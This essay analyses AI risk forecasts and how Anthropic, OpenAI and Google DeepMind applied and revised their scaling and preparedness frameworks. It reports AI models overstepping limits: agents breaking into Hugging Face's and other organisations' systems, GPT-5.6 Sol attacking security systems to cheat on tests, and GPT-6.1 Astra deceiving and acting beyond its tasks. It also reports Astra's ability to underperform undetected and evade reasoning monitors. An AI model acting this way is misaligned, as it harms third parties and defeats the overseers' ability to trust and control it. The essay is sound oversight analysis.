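### How far views on risk move

Forecasts of when AI will gain certain abilities have shifted by decades, but the typical estimate of the danger has hardly changed. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

Researchers whose median estimate stayed at 5% may have been reasoning consistently, though they may also have been stubborn. The chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes badly. Someone who raises the first from 80% to 90% should raise the product by only an eighth. Moving the expected arrival date from 2060 to 2047 changes even less if the question has no deadline. The estimate should rise substantially only if people think that an earlier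 arrival leaves too little time to prepare, or if they have learned something about how such systems behave. Researchers who stayed at 5% may have thought neither. The median also doesn't show changes in the highest and lowest estimates, and 5% is a round number of the kind people give when they have no better way to choose.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change people's minds about how dangerous AI is. It ran in April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions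 that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

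The laws of probability explain part of this. Let $C$ be a catastrophe and $E$ some earlier warning sign. The chance of $C$ can't be smaller than the chance of both happening, so

$$P(C)\ge P(E)\,P(C\mid E),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(C\mid E)\le\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}$$

If a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and a warning sign a 10% chance, seeing the sign can't consistently raise their estimate of catastrophe above 1.2%. A sceptic who fully expects AI to become very capable, and still sees almost no danger, has already judged that capability isn't a warning sign, so staying calm when it arrives is consistent with their forecast. A forecaster who gave an Olympiad gold a 2% chance could consistently have raised their estimate of the danger a lot when it happened, and if they didn't, they should be able to explain why the result wasn't evidence of danger.

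The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed and whether people would have time to respond, which makes it more surprising that evidence of faster progress moved the sceptics so little. The project had only 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so its results can't show how ordinary experts would behave.

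Betting directly on catastrophe is difficult because anyone who wins such a bet can't collect. Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay him a larger sum if the world still exists in 2030. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the publicity this was just a loan. People also can't learn much from the bet before the deadline, because the world may look the same until then whether or not it is about to end.

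Views on risk seem to change more when the question is narrower. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. They said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, which most of them didn't expect before 2030. They also said that safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Soon after they answered, testing showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched the virologists.

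## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it listed dangerous abilities, named the protections each would require, and said it would pause if the protections weren't ready. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could keep this promise itself, whereas the biosecurity specialists could say which safeguards would bring the risk back down but couldn't make anyone adopt them, and Etzioni had left it to an unspecified "we" to act on his warning signs.

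### The 2023 version

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. Level 3 was for models that showed a limited ability to act on their own, or that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Each level came with measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and misuse by customers. Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what protections such models would need.

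The tests had a safety margin. Anthropic was to test a model whenever its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could grow at most fourfold before the next test, so it would still not have reached that ability.

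Under the policy, if Anthropic became able to build bigger models than it could protect, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and the rest of the industry that the danger was real, and that governments would be helping to provide the required protections by the time these became too demanding for one company.

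### Revisions before the first trigger

In its first review of its own compliance, Anthropic found several lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one domain, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe.

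Version 2.0, of October 2024, loosened several rules. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to apply it. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. It also demoted one threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen this threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that the ability, at the level first described, didn't need such strong safeguards.

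These are respectable reasons, and the company published them before any model had triggered level 3. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also said that Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But version 2.0 widened the exception by no longer requiring an "extreme emergency." Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk, which could happen through ordinary competition.

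In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped another promise, to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That may be true, but the promise had ensured that the next stopping point would always be defined in advance. Seven weeks later, Anthropic put its first model under level 3 safeguards without having fully defined level 4.

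### Level 3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under level 3 safeguards. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It said that it had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at level 2.

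The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with such weapons. Anthropic says it developed them because of its policy, and that level 3 turned out to be affordable. It has kept these protections since and calls them a minimum for later models. Some other companies have adopted similar classifiers.

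The security measures are a more awkward case, because Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers they had to stop on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, the level 3 security standard required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 no longer required protection against any state-compromised insiders or any sophisticated insiders.

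Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats the protections, than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. But one capable thief could be enough, because a stolen model can be copied and passed on to people who can then use it without the classifiers. Anthropic could also have made this argument when it wrote the standard, and it cited nothing it had learned since. Even if the exclusion was right, narrowing the requirement a week before it applied invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old one.

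Anthropic kept its conditional commitment on safeguards against misuse before the trigger had clearly been met. It kept the security commitment only after making it easier to meet. That is still a better record than most in this history. The company had named a danger in 2023, and when it could no longer rule it out, it spent money and restricted its own product.

### Judging models against the higher thresholds

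After level 3, the next AI research threshold, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case", a document setting out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would engage in sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

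In May 2025, Anthropic had acted as if a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This time, the company made a subjective judgement that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but still did much of what crossing it would have required. The public got a document similar to the one it would have received if Anthropic had declared the threshold met, but the company avoided having to accept whatever else would follow from that declaration.

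Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in biology. By early 2026 Claude passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove the risk was high either, because being able to answer the questions doesn't mean being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

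### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omitted that commitment.

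The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain the level 3 protections itself. It now only recommends that developers across the industry protect model weights against theft by states (roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND) and make a strong argument before going ahead with a very capable model.

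The company also merged its two thresholds for AI research into one, close to the higher of the two. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason for these removals in the policy. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems.

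Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out when the company must still delay. Both conditions concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

1. Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
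2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that *its* risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall.

Neither condition applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when people would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds, and will have to use its judgement. Under these rules it must delay only if there is positive evidence that a condition holds, so uncertainty leaves it free to continue, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty led to stricter safeguards.

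Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost, though it needn't delay anything. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

### What Anthropic put in its place

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. It grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

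One of the first goals was for Anthropic to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared against bounties run from April to September. Anthropic met this specific goal early, and it is the kind of goal a company can meet without giving up a product launch.

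Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, must approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much the same danger anyway.

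To assess the danger from misaligned models, the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm they might attempt. It then discusses how the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

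Outside review is required if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can require a review of any other report, though that review may be private. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see almost the full report and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

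Anthropic has since revised the policy four times.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold as a doubling of overall AI progress, not of researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the trust demand an external review and gives it approval of reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
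| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a report; guarantees the full version to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The changes to the AI research threshold need some explanation, because both duties to delay depend on it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which means making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they multiply effective compute by nine. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, two such years in one would give

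$$(3\times 3)^2 = 81,$$

and not 18. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI were doing a great deal of the research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were drying up. It made this decision because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it while its own research was speeding up.

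### The argument over the pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did little to persuade anyone else. Second, if Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Third, governments had not stepped in. Some of the highest protections might be impossible without them, since RAND considers its top security level currently unachievable and likely to need help from national security agencies.

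The ambiguity is a poor reason for dropping a pause, even though it is real. The old policy worked well despite ambiguity in May 2025, when it required the company to add safeguards because the company couldn't rule out the danger.

The argument about competitors is much stronger. A pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on, and it could make matters worse if the cautious company falls behind. But Anthropic knew this in 2023, when it already had competitors and wrote an exception for reckless ones into its policy. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. It had instead changed its forecast of whether governments and other companies would join in. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

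Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the pledge. Mowshowitz collects much of the argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone complained that the original policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. He also cited the commitment to define the next stopping point by the time the company reached level 3. Anthropic later dropped that commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

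The policy had always allowed for revision, and Hubinger's defence is that he described where the lines were without promising that they would never move. That is a fair reading of the document, but it is much harder to reconcile with the image of the mast, since Ulysses had himself tied up precisely because he expected to change his mind. People decided whether to work for Anthropic, or to stop criticising it, partly because of such assurances. If the company can withdraw a commitment whenever keeping it looks unwise, it has promised only to do what it thinks best at the time.

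Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had any confidence in the policy and asked others to learn from having been wrong. But even the harshest critics didn't generally want Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should be held to account for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

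Williams and Freund reached a more favourable view, though they began with a negative one. They thought withdrawing the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would now bring it less public embarrassment. They were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new transparency, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own results. They suggested, among other things, a guaranteed level of staffing for the Roadmap and a board vote before the release of the most capable models.

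Williams and Freund defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small, whether or not that was true, so they preferred the honest withdrawal. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring a threshold met could trigger a pause. The strained decision on Opus 4.6 suggests this was a real problem. But Anthropic had a fourth option, a pause short enough for the company to survive, and by the end of the year it had chosen something like it.

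### A threshold met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, eight and a half months after it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it wasn't certain.

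METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, was given access to confidential data to check part of the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling. Zinner also reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed.

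METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had affected them. This is a real improvement on a company evaluating itself, but the public still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

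Under the old policy, a threshold much like this one would have required protection against theft by states, and a pause if that protection wasn't ready. The new policy instead calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, closer study of Claude's behaviour and an external review of heavily redacted reports. Anthropic must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close.

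Yet Anthropic did slow down, as Amodei had urged the industry to do in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones.

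A company that delays training because its security and alignment work needs more time is doing roughly what Anthropic promised in 2023. Anthropic could therefore still pause after withdrawing the pledge, but it alone would decide when, for how long, and what counted as ready. The episode also supports the argument about incentives, since the company declared the threshold met once doing so no longer required it to stop, which makes the declaration more believable but less useful for slowing development.

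The pause pledge best fits "dropped openly with a reason" among the outcomes set out at the start. Anthropic didn't move the goalposts, because it acted before a model had met the trigger. But its reason differs from Hofstadter's, who gave up chess as a sign because he learned that it was a bad one. Anthropic still thinks that automated AI research is dangerous, and still recommends the stronger protections to everyone. It withdrew the promise because being the only developer to keep it would require too great a sacrifice, though a promise to pause is useful only when pausing requires a sacrifice.

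Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the new waiting period as almost nothing. Even if six more generations of Claude were needed after self-improvement took off, waiting 14 days for each would add only twelve weeks. He compared this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" to its own significant disadvantage. He didn't say how long the pause would have to be, though Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in this race.

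In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation including compulsory audits and speed limits on self-improvement, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This latest promise depends on a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe.

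## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: thresholds reached and releases withheld

Anthropic's main competitors have made if-then commitments too. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what the company would do when a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

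In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the companies without one. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft in time for the summit, promised a final version within three months, and missed that deadline too.

The pledge probably had some effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their frameworks in the last weeks before the summit. It required much less of the leading developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023 and Google published its own four days before the signing. When OpenAI reported its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), it could cite a framework it had published before the pledge.

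### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Since April 2025 it has had two capability thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches *Critical* if it could open new routes. In cybersecurity, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

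Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also control the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The April 2025 version also called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. The leaders therefore decide whether the safeguards are good enough while running a business that would lose money if they decided the safeguards were inadequate.

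The 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than the exception Anthropic wrote in 2024, and the duty to announce the change is especially useful. But a company that need only be safer than its most careless competitor could still end up with very weak safeguards.

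### Models at the High level

The table gives the main cases in which OpenAI applied its thresholds.

| Date | Model | Level | Safeguards and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Training to refuse, automated checks on conversations, account bans |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | High in biology | The same kinds of protection |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Monitoring, with advanced functions for vetted users |
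| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | High in cybersecurity | A similar approach |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in both | Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities |

OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model had crossed it. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. The *GPT-5 System Card* records the same decision for GPT-5 in biology. By the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI was treating even the smaller models in a new family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The High level has repeatedly led to safeguards but has not kept these models off the market. An outside request did slow one release. Stan (2026),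 in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the safeguards work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, couldn't properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. That may be true, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had responded as promised.

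In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read the framework as requiring a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its overseers, as well as against misuse by customers. OpenAI hadn't put the safeguards against misbehaviour in place. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and it said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

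OpenAI may well have intended this interpretation from the start, but it explained it only once a model had met the High threshold, and it admitted having no definitive test of the extra condition. The trigger is therefore disputed, and OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and decided how to interpret it. That July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model that escaped was a different, unreleased one, but the break-in was the kind of harm that safeguards against misbehaviour should prevent.

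### The first Critical model

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and was monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

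Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials with experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer if the user opened a web file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

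OpenAI honoured much of its commitment by announcing the trigger quickly, adding safeguards during development and delaying parts of the work. It is less clear whether it kept the whole commitment. The 2025 wording called for a halt until the company had specified the safeguards for a Critical model, but some training and testing of Astra continued. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them. Some Astra workloads already met them, while a significant number were still paused. This partial halt would satisfy the framework only if the requirements were complete enough for the work that continued.

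OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Astra had no part in the break-in and was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, so the model that escaped was below that level, at which the framework required control of all the relevant risks during development. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The threshold was too high to cover the first serious accident, and OpenAI soon said that it needed to go beyond the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the planned revision.

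GPT-6 Astra refused prompts designed to extract forbidden cyber help 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving each model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model has more control over the reasoning it writes down, and it could underperform without detection when testers told it to do so on purpose. Monitoring that reasoning is one of the main safeguards the release relies on. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the trap test related to the model's training, and added that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a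 model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, objected more bluntly to inferring a model's alignment from counts of misbehaviour on everyday tasks.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in its title. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions.

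In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The fault may therefore have come with the improvement, since a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful but can also try to get around rules.

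OpenAI was already selling a model at Critical in cybersecurity, so the High and Critical thresholds alone can't explain the decision. The company was applying an alignment standard. It had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and the GPT-6 Astra system card mentions new alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. Outsiders could know that such tests existed and roughly what they covered, including whether a model respects security restrictions and stays within its authorised task. But OpenAI's announcements in August and early September gave no rate of deception or disobedience above which it would withhold a model.

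Benchmark makers publish exact triggers but don't promise to respond to them. OpenAI made an expensive response when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company could have checked the trigger. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a release in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't strictly count as an honoured conditional claim, though, because if OpenAI had released the model, no outsider could have shown that it had broken a promise.

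OpenAI continued to release other models in the 6.1 series. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model, and GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a form of deception.

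OpenAI may have fixed the problem in those seven weeks, the new model may never have had it, or the company may have relaxed its standard. To rule out the last possibility, an outsider would need the pass mark and both models' results on the same tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, includes alignment testing and close monitoring among the safeguards for models in internal use, but a company can keep running such tests after lowering the pass mark.

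### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In the February 2025 version, for example, a model reached one of the cyber levels if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Google also sets a lower *alert threshold* on its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. The first version of the framework aimed to test models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

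When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google prepares a response. If the model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case (an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve it before general release. However, Google warned in 2025 that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

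Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level and said it was preparing safeguards sooner and testing more often. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google released it with extra protections while it continued testing. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyberattack alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in Google's older set but did not fully solve any of the 13 in a newer set, so Google again concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

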